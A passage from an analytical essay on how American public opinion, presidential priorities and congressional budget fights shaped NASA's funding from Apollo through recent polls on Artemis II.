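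Kennedy's remark about being in "mid-journey" came from this discussion. He meant that a long project is hardest to defend in the middle, when people have begun paying for it but have seen few results.

Kennedy then asked Webb whether landing a man on the Moon was a good idea. Webb said it was. Kennedy asked why, and raised Abelson's objection by asking whether instruments could do the same much more cheaply. Webb said they could not, and gave two reasons. The goal of a landing had pushed NASA to build large rockets and design them for a definite purpose, without which they would not have succeeded. The Moon was also the first place where scientists could test theories about how the universe was formed.

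Webb's broader argument was that the programme's real legacy would be an ability "to use science and very advanced technologies to increase national power", throughout the economy. This is his best argument, because it doesn't depend on the Moon being worth visiting. But it assumes that a Moon landing would build that ability better than spending the same money directly on industry or research, and in these excerpts Webb mostly asserts this without showing it.

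His evidence that the public supported him was weaker. He had spoken to high school students in seventeen states, and he told Kennedy the young were "100%" in favour. Students listening to the head of NASA were not a representative sample of the public, and they were too young to vote.

Kennedy did not think Webb's case would be enough for the voters. He wanted to present the programme as a matter of national security rather than prestige, which was close to what Schlafly and Ward would later ask for in substance. But two days later he offered at the United Nations to cooperate with the Soviets, which made a military justification much harder to make. A senior congressman wrote the next day to ask whether he still wanted a strong space programme, and Kennedy answered that the country could cooperate only from a position of strength.

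### Abernathy and Paine at the launch site

Civil rights leaders objected that the country was paying for a trip to the Moon while many of its citizens went hungry. In 1969 the poverty rate was 31.1 per cent among Black Americans and 9.5 per cent among white Americans, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead*. The Poor People's Campaign had been making this comparison with Apollo since 1968, when its supporters drove mule-drawn wagons from Mississippi to Washington. According to the Amistad Research Center's *Poor People's Campaign publicized poverty in '68*, one sign on the wagons read "Which is better? Send man to moon or feed him on Earth?"

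Ralph Abernathy led the campaign after his friend Martin Luther King was assassinated. On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 took off, he brought mules, a wagon and a group of poor families to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Estimates of the crowd range from 150 to 500 people. Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Webb as head of NASA, came out to meet them in a field.

In *Why Civil Rights Activists Protested the Moon Landing*, Niiler (2019) quotes the account Paine wrote afterwards. Abernathy told Paine that a fifth of the population lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care, and that the money for space should go to them. He then asked that ten of the families be allowed to watch the launch, that NASA support the movement against poverty and hunger, and that its engineers work on hunger.

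Paine said that if NASA could solve poverty by not launching the rocket, "then we would not push that button". He added that Apollo was "child's play" compared with solving poverty. He hoped Abernathy would use NASA's success to spur the country to tackle other problems, and he offered the families tickets to the launch. Abernathy prayed for the astronauts and said he was as proud as anyone of the achievement, but he demanded the same effort for starving people.

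Paine's line about the button was true and easy to say, because the country had already paid for the rocket, so cancelling the launch would have saved very little, and Abernathy had not asked him to cancel it. The "child's play" remark was a more serious answer. Engineers can tell whether they have reached the Moon, but people disagree about what causes poverty and what would count as ending it, so a successful Moon landing is poor evidence that the same methods would work on poverty.

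NASA tried to keep Paine's promise. Its engineers adapted spacecraft sensors to measure air pollution in cities, and used spacecraft insulation in walls and windows for public housing. Neil Maher, a historian who has written about Apollo and the protest movements, told Niiler that this was "more of an advertising effort".

Sylvia Drew, a lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, made an argument that Paine's answers don't address. Reaching the Moon, she said, "proves that we do what we want to do as a nation". If hunger and discrimination continued, it followed that the nation was not committed to ending them. On this view, NASA's success made the country look worse, because it could no longer claim to be incapable of doing hard things.

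### "Whitey on the Moon" and who opposed Apollo

Much of the Black press agreed with Abernathy. The historian David Nye found that most Black newspapers ran editorials and cartoons attacking the space programme, and Roy Wilkins, head of the NAACP, called the Moon shot "a cause for shame". On the day of the landing, about 50,000 people, most of them Black, attended a concert in Harlem, where the crowd booed the only mention of the touchdown.

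The poet Gil Scott-Heron released "Whitey on the Moon" the following year. He set the hardships of poor Black Americans ("No hot water, no toilets, no lights") against the refrain that a white man was on the Moon, and complained that the money he had made the previous year had paid for it. Like Weaver's list, the poem is partly an argument about priorities, but it is also about who pays for a national triumph and who shares in it. The complaint gained some force from a 1969 report in the magazine *Jet* that NASA had one of the government's worst records for hiring minorities.

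Jalopnik's *The Case Against The Apollo 11 Moon Mission* reports Nye's finding that support for Apollo was strongest among men, the educated and the wealthy, and that opposition was strongest among Black Americans, women, the poor and the least educated. This ranking does not measure how far apart the groups were. But Black Americans were only about 11 per cent of the population, and 56 per cent of Americans told Harris in 1970 that the landing had not been worth the money. Even if every Black American had held that view, about four-fifths of the people who held it would have been of other races.

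### Would the savings have gone to the critics' causes?

In May 1970 Ernst Stuhlinger, a senior scientist at NASA, answered a letter from Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun in Zambia. She had asked how he could propose spending billions on a flight to Mars while children were starving. In his reply, *Why Explore Space?* (Stuhlinger, 1970), he told a story about a German count who gave generously to the poor but also supported a man who ground lenses. The townspeople, who were suffering from the plague, called this a waste, but the man's work helped lead to the microscope, which did more against disease than all the count's charity could have done.

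Stuhlinger admits that the story is only "supposedly true", and he chose it knowing that it ended well. Other patrons presumably paid for hobbies that came to nothing. He also expected satellites that monitor crops, soil and rainfall to add billions of dollars a year to the world's harvests, but such satellites don't need astronauts. Their benefits are a reason to fund the programme Etzioni wanted, rather than the journey to Mars that the nun had asked about.

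His point about budgets is much stronger. He explained that if Congress refused NASA's request, the money would not go to hungry children, because the government would not collect it unless another department had won an increase. He makes the process sound a little too rigid, since a president does weigh programmes against each other when drawing up a budget. But somebody would still have had to propose spending more on the poor and persuade Congress to agree.

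The House's actions in October 1963 support him. That month it cut NASA's budget, and it also cut the National Science Foundation's request from $589 million to $323 million and barred the foundation from starting new programmes. The Senate was expected to restore part of the money. Even so, the House had given scientists little reason to hope that money cut from NASA would go to other research.

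The physicist Ralph Lapp made a more modest demand in *A Case for Cutting NASA's Budget*. He wrote that giving up the post-Apollo programme would save $3 billion a year and "could signal a new order of national priorities", above all to people in the ghettos. Congress could send that signal without giving them any of the savings.

Fifty years after the landing, Sylvia Drew, by then Sylvia Drew Ivie, told Smithsonian Magazine that the country could have afforded both the Moon and the fight against poverty, but "we just didn't have a desire to do both". Watts, a poor district of Los Angeles, had one grocery store when its residents rose up in 1965, and she said it still had one in 2019.

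## Did public opinion cut NASA's budget?

Public opinion probably had little to do with the largest cuts to NASA's budget, most of which came before the first Moon landing. It mattered more after the landing, when President Nixon was choosing what NASA should do next. Even then, he had other reasons to spend less and had acted on them before he brought up the polls.

NASA's appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, which began in July 1964. According to Apollo Explorer, they fell by $75 million and then by $207 million over the next two years. After that they fell much faster. These were the main steps:

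| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $5.45 billion | $5.25 billion |
| 1966 | $5.26 billion | $5.18 billion |
| 1967 | $5.01 billion | $4.97 billion |
| 1968 | $5.10 billion | about $4.59 billion |
| 1970 | about $3.7 billion | $3.70 billion |
| 1971 | $3.33 billion | $3.27 billion |

The last two rows come from *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999), a history that NASA published. NASA's budget was lowest in fiscal 1974, at just over $3 billion, about a third of its peak after adjusting for inflation. Before adjusting for inflation, about 70 per cent of the fall had happened by fiscal 1970. The White House had requested the fiscal 1970 budget before the Moon landing, and Congress approved almost exactly that amount.

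NASA's share of federal spending peaked at nearly 4.4 per cent in 1966, a year after its appropriations peaked. The share depends on outlays, which lag behind appropriations, and in 1966 NASA was still paying for hardware that Congress had approved in earlier years. In a 1999 radio interview, Charles Schultze, President Johnson's budget director from 1965 to 1968, recalled spending of about $6 billion that year, more than Congress had ever appropriated for NASA in a single year. The interview appears in The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter*.

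Logsdon (2014), in *Lessons from the Past*, prefers to measure NASA's budget as a share of discretionary non-defence spending, the part of the federal budget in which it competes. That share was 19 per cent in 1966, just above 8 per cent when Nixon took office in January 1969, and about 6 per cent by mid-1973. About eleven of the thirteen percentage points were therefore lost before Nixon's presidency. NASA's appropriations fell by less than a third between fiscal 1965 and fiscal 1970, so growth in other programmes must explain part of the drop in its share.

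### The White House cut of 1965

The first large cut after the 1965 peak was to the fiscal 1967 budget, and President Johnson and his budget officials made 93 per cent of it. NASA asked for $5.58 billion, Johnson reduced this to $5.012 billion before Congress voted, and Congress took off another $44 million, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*.

They made these decisions in the last months of 1965. Webb, the head of NASA, appealed to Johnson at his Texas ranch in December and lost. Since nobody was willing to cut funding for the Moon landing, the cuts fell on Apollo Applications, a plan to use Apollo's rockets and spacecraft for longer flights in Earth orbit and on the Moon. According to American Spacecraft's *Apollo Applications*, NASA's planners first wanted $450 million for it, while budget officials had about $100 million in mind. Johnson's final request was for $42 million.

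The polls of October 1965 were among the most favourable to Apollo. People still preferred to spend the money on other things, but opinion was no worse than when NASA's budget was growing, so a change in opinion cannot explain why Johnson cut the budget then.

The Vietnam War and the Great Society, Johnson's programme of social spending, fit the timing of the cuts much better. In the summer of 1965, Johnson announced that he would keep the federal budget within $100 billion while paying for Medicare and the War on Poverty. That year the number of American troops in Vietnam rose from 23,000 to 184,000. The following February, Physics Today's *Budgetary restraints* (1966) reported that pressure from an expected $60 billion defence budget had forced NASA to cancel a solar observatory and postpone a robotic mission to Mars, while Apollo stayed on schedule.

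The Vietnam War cost far more than the War on Poverty. Schultze guessed that by the end of the decade the war was adding $20 billion to $25 billion a year to federal spending, three or four times the cost of the space programme. The War on Poverty was then costing about $1.8 billion. But their effects on NASA's budget are hard to separate, because Johnson was determined not to cut his new social programmes to pay for the war, so the money had to come from elsewhere.

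Webb thought Johnson's support had begun to weaken well before either of them. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *James E. Webb -- Interview I* (1969), he recalled a meeting in December 1963, about a month after Kennedy's assassination. Johnson needed Senator Harry Byrd's vote for a tax bill, and Byrd would not give it unless NASA spent less than $5 billion. Webb agreed to this at Johnson's request. He called it the president's "first withdrawal of support", though he then said "priorities" would be a better word. Webb added that Johnson hoped to make up for it the following year, "but he never could".

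The limit can't have done much direct damage, since NASA's spending went well above $5 billion within three years. The story does show that a president who liked the space programme, and whose home state had many of its facilities, could rank it below a tax bill within weeks of taking office. Webb's account doesn't mention voters' views of the Moon programme.

### The tax fight and the Apollo 1 fire

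Johnson put off asking for a tax rise to pay for the war because, according to Schultze, he expected Congress to demand cuts to the Great Society in return. Schultze also suspected, though he never heard Johnson say so, that the president feared that rallying support for a war tax would stir up so much patriotism that he would lose control to those who wanted to bomb without limit.

By early 1967 Johnson could wait no longer. Congress insisted on spending cuts, and the administration agreed to find about $2.5 billion. Schultze proposed taking about $350 million of that from space, which he described as slightly more than NASA's proportional share. Congress meanwhile cut NASA's request for fiscal 1968 by $517 million. When Johnson signed the law authorising NASA's programmes in August, he said he would not resist the cut. He said the deficit might reach $29 billion instead of the $8.1 billion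 forecast that January, and the country had to distinguish "between the necessary and the desirable".

The Apollo 1 fire of January 1967 also did NASA some harm in Congress. *A Robotic and Piloted Planetary Exploration Program for the 1970s* (2022) says the investigation angered members by revealing that NASA had not told them about long-running problems with the spacecraft's main contractor, North American Aviation. Don Fuqua, a Florida congressman, thought the fire most affected colleagues who had been neither strong supporters nor critics of the agency. But American Spacecraft's *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969* says that NASA might have escaped serious consequences in more prosperous times, and that the deficit was the biggest issue in Congress by mid-1967.

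The pattern of the cuts supports that judgment. Congress took only 2 per cent from the $2.55 billion request for Apollo, the obvious target if members had wanted to punish NASA for the fire. It cut space science by 22 per cent and Apollo Applications by 31 per cent, and gave nothing to Voyager, a plan to land robots on Mars (unrelated to the later probes of that name), or to studies of more distant missions. None of these had anything to do with the fire. NASA had not yet built much for most of them, so members could cut them without wasting a large investment or leaving a national commitment unfinished.

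NASA also hurt its own case for funding. Joseph Karth, who chaired a House subcommittee on space, was trying to win support for Voyager when he learned that the agency was inviting companies to study missions that would send astronauts to Mars and Venus in the 1970s. He said he was "absolutely astounded", and that anyone who persisted with such plans was "going to be stopped".

Accounts of what Apollo Applications received for fiscal 1968 disagree, mostly because they quote different stages of the budget. Johnson requested $454.7 million. In August, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 90-67* (1967) authorised up to $347.7 million, which set a ceiling but provided no money. Congress appropriated $315.5 million, though American Spacecraft gives $300 million. In September Webb moved some of that money to the office that tracked spacecraft, leaving $253 million in NASA's operating plan. Apollo Explorer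 presents this last figure as Congress's choice. Some accounts give $122 million, which matches none of these stages and whose origin is unclear. The safer figure for what Congress provided is $315.5 million.

### Why nothing replaced Apollo

Part of the decline would have happened without any opposition. Schultze explained that Apollo's costs were already starting to fall because contractors had built most of the big equipment. The White House requested $2.55 billion for Apollo in fiscal 1968 and $2.04 billion in fiscal 1969, a drop of a fifth, and Congress cut only $14 million from the second request. Delays reduced spending further, since NASA could not pay for rockets that were not finished. Schultze noted that spending in the year after he recommended a cut was even lower than he had recommended.

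An agency shrinks after finishing an expensive project only if it has no other project of the same size to start. NASA had plenty of proposals. Logsdon slightly overstates Johnson's opposition when he writes that Johnson refused to approve any of them between 1966 and 1968. Johnson requested $454.7 million for Apollo Applications in fiscal 1968 and $439.6 million in fiscal 1969, when the programme eventually received $150 million. But he didn't fight for the money, and he never gave NASA a new goal for after the Moon landing. Webb doubted that Johnson had ever properly taken in NASA's long report on its future, because he was "so busy with other things".

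Johnson seems to have thought of this as a postponement. Webb thought Johnson had "almost a supreme confidence" that he could give NASA more money later and that it would catch up. Webb objected that a large space project took five or six years to prepare, so NASA could not make up for a year's delay in starting by working faster. By the time Nixon took office, the Moon landing was six months away and NASA had nothing comparable under construction.

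NASA's budget became easier to cut as the space race neared its end. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that by 1966 the success of Gemini had convinced many Americans that they had already beaten the Soviets. It also says that public support surged in 1961 and then faded, but such a surge is hard to reconcile with Gallup's poll from 1961. In October 1968, staff at the Bureau of the Budget, the forerunner of OMB, examined the case for sending people into space after Apollo. Apart from competition with the Soviet Union, they found only unquantifiable arguments in support of "ultimate purposes that are unclear".

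The race was not over when they wrote this. In September a Soviet spacecraft, Zond 5, had carried two turtles around the Moon and back, and Webb called it the most important demonstration of space capability by any nation so far. The flight raised the possibility that a cosmonaut would go next, and NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon that December. NASA's budget still kept falling. Fear of losing could speed up a flight if the hardware already existed, but it no longer persuaded anyone to fund the next programme.

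### What Schultze remembered about public pressure

If public hostility was forcing Johnson to cut NASA's budget, his budget director, Schultze, should have known. Schultze considered human spaceflight a great show with few benefits for its cost. Early in 1966 he advised Johnson to delay the Moon landing until the 1970s and cancel the projects that were to follow it, but Johnson refused. In 1967 Schultze suggested that giving up the deadline "in the name of competing national priorities" would be better than missing it for technical reasons. Johnson reluctantly accepted some cuts but kept the deadline; Schultze later said that "getting to the Moon was in concrete."

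The interviewer, Richard Paul, asked Schultze whether anyone had used the riots in American cities to justify cutting Apollo. He didn't think so. He thought the riots had, on balance, led to pressure for more spending on the inner cities, but he did not remember anyone connecting this with NASA's budget. He vaguely remembered people asking why a country that could send a man to the Moon couldn't teach people to read. He found the comparison idiotic, but pointed out that people who made it were treating the space programme as a model to copy.

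Paul also asked about pressure from liberals in Congress. "Well not a lot," Schultze answered, "because a lot of the liberals were in states that had funding." This is a plausible reason why the critics had limited success. NASA and its contractors employed nearly 400,000 people in 1966, and a senator who agreed with Etzioni's book might still have had an Apollo factory in his or her state.

Schultze's testimony has limits. He gave it more than thirty years later, said repeatedly that he had forgotten the details, and could not remember why he wrote the 1967 memo. He admitted that he might have used the argument about social needs when looking for cuts, and his phrase "competing national priorities" suggests that he did. He was also in a poor position to know what voters were telling their representatives. Still, he remembered the fights over Vietnam and taxes clearly, and he would probably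 have remembered public anger about the Moon too if it had been nearly as important.

Public indifference may have contributed more to the cuts than public anger. Olin Teague, a Texas congressman and one of NASA's most powerful allies, said in 1970 that space was the easiest thing in Congress to vote against, and that a member could vote to kill the entire programme and "you won't get one letter". He was exaggerating, given how many people NASA employed. But if he was even roughly right, voters were not demanding cuts but would not punish members who supported them, and this had been true for years before the Moon landing.

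### Nixon and the polls

The most direct evidence that public opinion affected NASA's budget comes from a meeting in January 1970, when Nixon explained to Paine, Webb's successor, why he was rejecting NASA's plans. According to Logsdon, Nixon said that the polls and the people he talked to indicated that "the mood of the people was for cuts in space".

Nixon was right about the polls. After Apollo 11, Gallup found a majority against going to Mars, and in October 1969 *Newsweek* reported that 56 per cent of the public wanted him to spend less on space and only 10 per cent wanted him to spend more. But by the time he said this to Paine, he had been working towards a smaller NASA for most of a year and had given different reasons.

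In March 1969, Nixon told Paine that the budget director, Robert Mayo, was looking for savings across the government (Nixon, 1969, *RN Letter to Dr. Paine on Space Task Force*). In June, Nixon told Mayo that fighting inflation would control the fiscal 1971 budget. Two weeks later, a White House aide, Clay Whitehead, wrote that the president wanted to see what NASA would look like on $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year, compared with the roughly $3.7 billion it was then receiving.

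Whitehead's memo is evidence against the view that the White House cut NASA's budget because the public had lost interest. He wrote it three weeks before Apollo 11 launched. He expected a successful mission to excite the public, and his main concern was that NASA would exploit "the enthusiasm generated by a success of Apollo 11" to push Nixon into an expensive commitment. He recommended that someone calm the agency down.

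Paine went ahead anyway. On 4 August, two weeks after the landing, NASA presented the Space Task Group with a plan for astronauts to leave for Mars on 12 November 1981 and arrive the following August. Nixon had asked the group, a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew, to recommend what should follow Apollo. Meanwhile, budget officials were drawing up alternatives, including one that gave NASA $1.5 billion a year, with no human spaceflight after July 1970.

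Before the committee reported, Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman met Agnew to get Mars removed from its recommendations. In his memoirs, quoted by Heppenheimer, he recalled telling Agnew, "There is no money for a Mars trip. The President has already decided that." Ehrlichman thought a flight to Mars would be "very popular with many people", and that Nixon would be blamed if the committee proposed it and he had to refuse.

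The committee compromised in its report of 15 September, which made Mars a goal for some time before the end of the century. The report's three main options would have raised NASA's budget to between $5.5 billion and $9.4 billion within ten years. Mayo advised Nixon not to endorse any of them. He thought the costs were "significantly underestimated" and warned that Nixon could lose control of the budget.

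Paine kept losing the negotiations that followed. In October he asked for an appropriation of $4.5 billion for fiscal 1971. In December Nixon set the figure at $3.7 billion, explaining through an aide that he did not have enough money. Early in January he lowered it to $3.53 billion. Later that month, after economists reduced their estimates of tax revenue, he ordered every department to cut its budget by 2.5 per cent and took another $200 million from NASA, which was about 6 per cent of its remaining budget and more than its share of the cuts.

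Only one of these steps has a clear link to opinion outside the White House. Before NASA's budget was cut from $3.7 billion to $3.53 billion, Bryce Harlow, who handled Nixon's relations with Congress, warned that Congress would not support the higher figure. If members were reading the polls, as Heppenheimer believes, public opinion may have cost NASA some or all of that $170 million. The full gap between Paine's request and Nixon's final figure was roughly $1.16 billion. Two other aides had separately concluded that NASA could manage on less, so the $170 million cut had more than one cause.

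Nixon therefore seems to have cited the polls mainly to defend a choice he had already made, though they may still have mattered to him. The *Newsweek* poll came out two months before his December decision, and a president as alert to voters as Nixon would have known that he could cut NASA's budget at little political risk. Logsdon thinks Nixon lacked personal interest in more Moon flights and also judged that the public would not support an expensive programme of exploration.

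Like Nixon, Kennedy faced polls showing that most Americans did not want to pay for a flight to the Moon, but he went ahead because he thought the Cold War required it. Nixon could have ignored the polls too, but he had no similar reason to. Whitehead recalled that neither NASA nor anyone else had ever given the White House a "compelling reason to push space". Public opinion was unfavourable under both presidents, so it can't by itself explain why one expanded the programme and the other cut it.

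### The statement of March 1970 and the votes in Congress

On 7 March 1970 Nixon announced that space should become "a normal and regular part of our national life", without crash timetables, and that spending on it had to find its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities". Logsdon calls this policy the "Nixon space doctrine". During Apollo, the government had formally given the Moon landing the highest national priority. Now NASA would have to compete with every other agency, and Nixon gave it a low priority. Johnson had made larger cuts but put off this choice. Logsdon considers Nixon's decision more important because, in his view, most later presidents accepted the same arrangement.

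The drafting of the statement provides some evidence that Apollo's critics had influenced Nixon. He told his staff he did not want to seem to be taking money from social programmes "to fund spectacular crash programs out in space", which was close to Abernathy's complaint at the launch site. But Nixon was worried about how he would look, and he had already settled NASA's budget, so the critics probably influenced his wording more than his spending.

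In 1970, opponents of NASA's next projects came close to defeating them in Congress. NASA was asking for $110 million to design a space station and a reusable shuttle to supply it. In April, Representative Karth proposed deleting all the money for both, telling the House that they were an indirect way to start a Mars programme. With most members absent, the vote was 53 to 53, and under House rules the tie defeated his proposal. In July, Senator Walter Mondale tried to remove the same $110 million and lost by 28 votes to 32.

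Paine and the Senate's Republican leader, Hugh Scott, expected more attempts to cut NASA's budget the next day. They reasoned that senators would be more willing to spare NASA if they had already had a chance to vote against it, so they persuaded Barry Goldwater to propose a small increase for the Senate to reject, which it did by 58 votes to 15. Attempts to cut the budget by $136 million and by $300 million followed. Senator Fulbright, who had tried to cut Apollo in 1964, proposed the larger cut, saying, "Certainly sewers are more important than going to the moon." Each attempt failed by five votes.

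Whether or not the decoy worked, Congress gave NASA $3.269 billion, only 2 per cent less than Nixon had requested, even though legislators had repeated the critics' arguments for hours. As in 1965, the White House had made most of the cuts.

### The cancelled landings and the shuttle

Two of the cancelled Moon landings were lost because of that last 2 per cent. NASA had already dropped Apollo 20 when Paine, needing to find savings, gave up two more flights in September 1970. This saved $42 million at once and about $800 million over several years, on a programme that had already cost nearly $24 billion and for which most of the hardware existed. Congress had not ordered him to cancel them. He could have taken the money from the shuttle and the station, but he chose to protect NASA's future projects at the expense of its current one. "That decision had several parents, not just Richard Nixon,"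 Logsdon writes in a book reviewed by The Space Review in *After Apollo*.

Nixon would have gone further. *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (Logsdon, 2014) recounts that by December 1969 he was telling associates he saw no need to go to the Moon six more times. The near-disaster of Apollo 13 the following April made him fear for later crews, and in 1971 he tried to cancel Apollo 16 and 17, partly because an accident might happen in an election year. His advisers talked him out of it. He was thinking about voters, but he was worried about how they would react to astronauts' deaths rather than about their boredom with the programme.

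Nixon himself found astronauts exciting. Heppenheimer quotes Ehrlichman's recollection that he came off the telephone to a crew on the Moon "as high as a kite". He liked heroes and did not want to be the president who ended American spaceflight. But in 1971, according to The Space Review, he told an adviser that he didn't "give a damn about space".

The shuttle suited a president with those views. NASA dropped the station and concentrated on the shuttle as a separate project. In May 1971 OMB proposed to hold the agency to $3.2 billion a year for the next five years, and NASA responded by limiting shuttle spending to $1 billion in any year. George Low, NASA's deputy head, had already argued that the shuttle would keep Americans in space "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". Nixon announced his approval of the shuttle on 5 January 1972.

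Nixon approved the space shuttle in 1972 although about half the public wanted the country to do less in space, as it had since 1969. Logsdon finds that he did so to keep astronauts flying, for the shuttle's possible military uses, and to create aerospace jobs in California, a state he considered crucial to his re-election that November. NASA and its contractors had expected to employ only 140,000 people by the end of 1971, about a third of the number in 1966. Workers who had lost jobs at aircraft plants were much more likely to base their vote on the space programme than people who had told pollsters that it cost too much.

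## Why did NASA's reputation recover while its share of spending did not?

Americans think much better of Apollo than they did in the 1970s, and far fewer of them want to cut spending on space. NASA's share of the federal budget still shrank from nearly 4.4 per cent in 1966 to about 0.5 per cent in 2018. Its reputation could recover while its share fell because most people who like NASA rarely think about it, have little idea what it costs, and would put almost anything else ahead of it.

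### How far opinion recovered

In 1979, ten years after the first landing, 47 per cent of Americans told CBS News and the New York Times that the Moon programme had been worth it. According to the National Research Council, that share rose to 66 per cent in 1994 and 71 per cent in 2009. Other pollsters found lower support, but it also rose. Edwards-Levy reports that 39 per cent thought the costs justified in a Harris poll in 1970, 41 per cent in an NBC and Associated Press poll in 1979, and 64 per cent in a Gallup poll in 2019. Opinion of Apollo therefore seems to have changed little in the 1970s and improved most between 1979 and 1994.

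Interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS) first remind people that the country faces many problems, "none of which can be solved easily or inexpensively", according to The Planetary Society's *GSS on Space Expenditures*. They then ask whether it spends too much, too little or about the right amount on space exploration. The New Atlantis puts the share answering "too much" at 59 per cent in 1973, about 40 per cent in the early 1980s and 24 per cent in 2021. (Michaud's figure for 1973 is 61 per cent. Gaps that small usually come from how analysts treat people who gave no answer.)

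The share answering "too little" rose less, and not steadily. Demo Memo's *(Only) 23% Want to Spend More on Space Exploration* (2019) gives 8 per cent in 1975, 18.4 per cent in 1988, 10.3 per cent in 1998 and 22.8 per cent in 2018. On balance, then, most of the people who stopped wanting cuts became content with NASA's funding rather than wanting more. Demo Memo also says the 8 per cent in 1975 makes it "easy to see why" Apollo ended, but the last crew had left the Moon in 1972, three years before that survey.

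The difference between the parties has also narrowed. In 2008, Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to say the country spent too much on space, and by 2021 the gap was four points.

NASA's reputation never had far to recover. Launius finds that more than 70 per cent of Americans had a favourable impression of the space programme in every poll that asked between 1978 and 1999. At the start of that period, fewer than half thought the Moon landings had been worth the money, so many people liked the space programme but doubted the value of the landings.

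Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,021 adults on 3–5 April, while the Artemis II crew were on their way to the Moon. Eighty per cent had a favourable view of NASA, though only 31 per cent had a very favourable one. Asked to choose between two statements, 62 per cent said the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs, while 34 per cent said the costs outweighed the benefits. Harris had found almost the reverse in 1970, but Harris named a price and Ipsos did not, so wording probably accounts for some of the change. YouGov found less support the same month when it mentioned taxpayers. In *This poll is over the moon*, 48 per cent called space missions a good use of taxpayer money and 30 per cent disagreed.

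### Why people think better of Apollo now

In 1967, calling Apollo worth the money meant agreeing to keep paying for it, but by 2009 the country had long since finished paying, so the same answer meant giving up nothing. Many of the people answering were also from a younger generation. Adults under forty in 2009 had not been alive for the first landing and had grown up hearing about it as a national triumph.

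Polls about paying for new missions support this explanation. In 2005 Gallup repeated its 1969 question about setting aside money to land an astronaut on Mars. Forty per cent were in favour and 58 per cent against, compared with 39 and 53 per cent in 1969. Approval of Apollo had risen by more than twenty points in the meantime, but support for funding a Mars landing had hardly changed. In a 2019 CBS poll, 71 per cent favoured sending astronauts to explore the Moon again, but only 45 per cent thought giving NASA an extra $1.6 billion to do it by 2024 was a good use of money.

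Films may have helped. In the summer of 1995 *Apollo 13* came out and the space shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir for the first time. Launius finds that poll respondents switched around then from favouring robotic missions to favouring astronauts. *Apollo 13* can't explain most of Apollo's recovery, however, because 66 per cent already thought the programme worth it a year before the film came out. The New Atlantis suggests that *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, both from 1977, may have softened opposition to space spending in the late 1970s. The dates fit, but there is no evidence that the people who saw the films were the ones who changed their minds.

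Fatal accidents did surprisingly little damage to NASA's reputation. Public support for the agency rose after the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, 73 per cent of respondents to an Associated Press poll said the country should keep sending people into space. Nixon had feared that the death of a crew would hurt him politically. It might have, but these accidents did not turn voters against the programme.

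### Popular, but near the bottom of the list

People rate NASA well when pollsters ask about it alone, but they rank it low against other national priorities. In the 2012 GSS, space came sixteenth of eighteen national problems in the share of people who wanted more spending, ahead of only welfare and foreign aid. In a 2004 Pew poll, 10 per cent said that expanding the space programme should be a top priority for the president and Congress, the lowest share for any of the twenty-two choices. The next lowest, campaign finance reform, had 24 per cent.

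The Ipsos poll of April 2026 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Sixty-nine per cent said that landing astronauts on the Moon was at least somewhat important, but only 32 per cent called it very or extremely important. Seventy per cent gave that higher rating to monitoring the Earth's climate, weather and natural disasters.

Many Americans pay little attention to NASA. While astronauts were on their way to the Moon, 23 per cent of Americans told Ipsos they had heard a lot about the mission and 19 per cent said they had heard nothing. In 2023, a third of people told Pew they had heard or read nothing about NASA in the previous twelve months. The Space Review pointed out that those months included an uncrewed flight around the Moon, the first images from the James Webb Space Telescope and a spacecraft hitting an asteroid to change its orbit.

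The attentive public for space peaked at 9 per cent of adults in 1985 and later fell to about 5 per cent. In 2012, 45 per cent of those who were very interested in space thought the country spent too little on it, against 11 per cent of the moderately interested and 6 per cent of the uninterested. But only 21 per cent of adults were very interested, so those who were very interested and wanted more spending made up roughly a tenth of adults.

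*Who's supporting space activities?* (Whitman Cobb, 2011) used the GSS to identify this "issue public", the part of the population that supports space activities, and stressed that space has little appeal for everyone else. Such a small group can matter more than its size suggests. If most voters will neither reward nor punish a member of Congress for a vote on NASA, the few who write letters are nearly the only ones the member hears from. But they are too few to demand another Apollo. The survey *The Next Frontier* (Global Strategy Group, June 2026) found that few voters thought the country spent too much on space, but that most were comfortable with current spending and hesitant to raise it without a compelling reason.

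The public's ranking of NASA's tasks doesn't seem to guide how the agency spends its money either. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of respondents said monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority, while 12 per cent said so of sending astronauts to the Moon. NASA's asteroid-defence office got $138 million that year, about half of one per cent of the agency's $25.4 billion budget (Borowitz and Muir-Harmony, 2023, *Most Americans support NASA but don't think it should prioritize sending people*). Human spaceflight regularly gets the largest share.

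### What people think NASA costs

Most Americans greatly overestimate NASA's budget. In 1997 their average guess was 20 per cent of federal spending, when the true figure was below 1 per cent. Launius calculates that a 20 per cent share would have given NASA $328 billion that year. The average guess was 24 per cent in 2007, according to HKS Student Review's *Everybody loves space but nobody wants to pay for it*. A 2018 survey found an average of 6.4 per cent, which was still about thirteen times the true share. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot, so the typical person may be less mistaken than these figures suggest.

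The 2018 survey also asked how much of the federal budget NASA should get, and the average answer was 7.5 per cent. Business Insider's *Most Americans don't know NASA's share of the federal budget* reported that 85 per cent of people would give the agency a big raise. That reading is generous because it compares the share people preferred with NASA's actual share, not with the share they thought it got. Someone who thought NASA got 10 per cent and preferred 5 wanted to halve its budget, but would be counted as wanting to multiply it by ten.

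According to HKS Student Review, such misconceptions make it unsurprising that more than 70 per cent of Americans want NASA's budget to stay the same or fall. If the misconceptions are the cause, correcting them should change people's minds. Alan Steinberg, who studies public opinion on space, tested this on 430 students at the University of Houston in 2011 and 2012. *Testing the Neil deGrasse Tyson Effect*, published in The Space Review, describes how students responded when told that NASA gets about half a penny of each tax dollar, as the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had been telling audiences for years.

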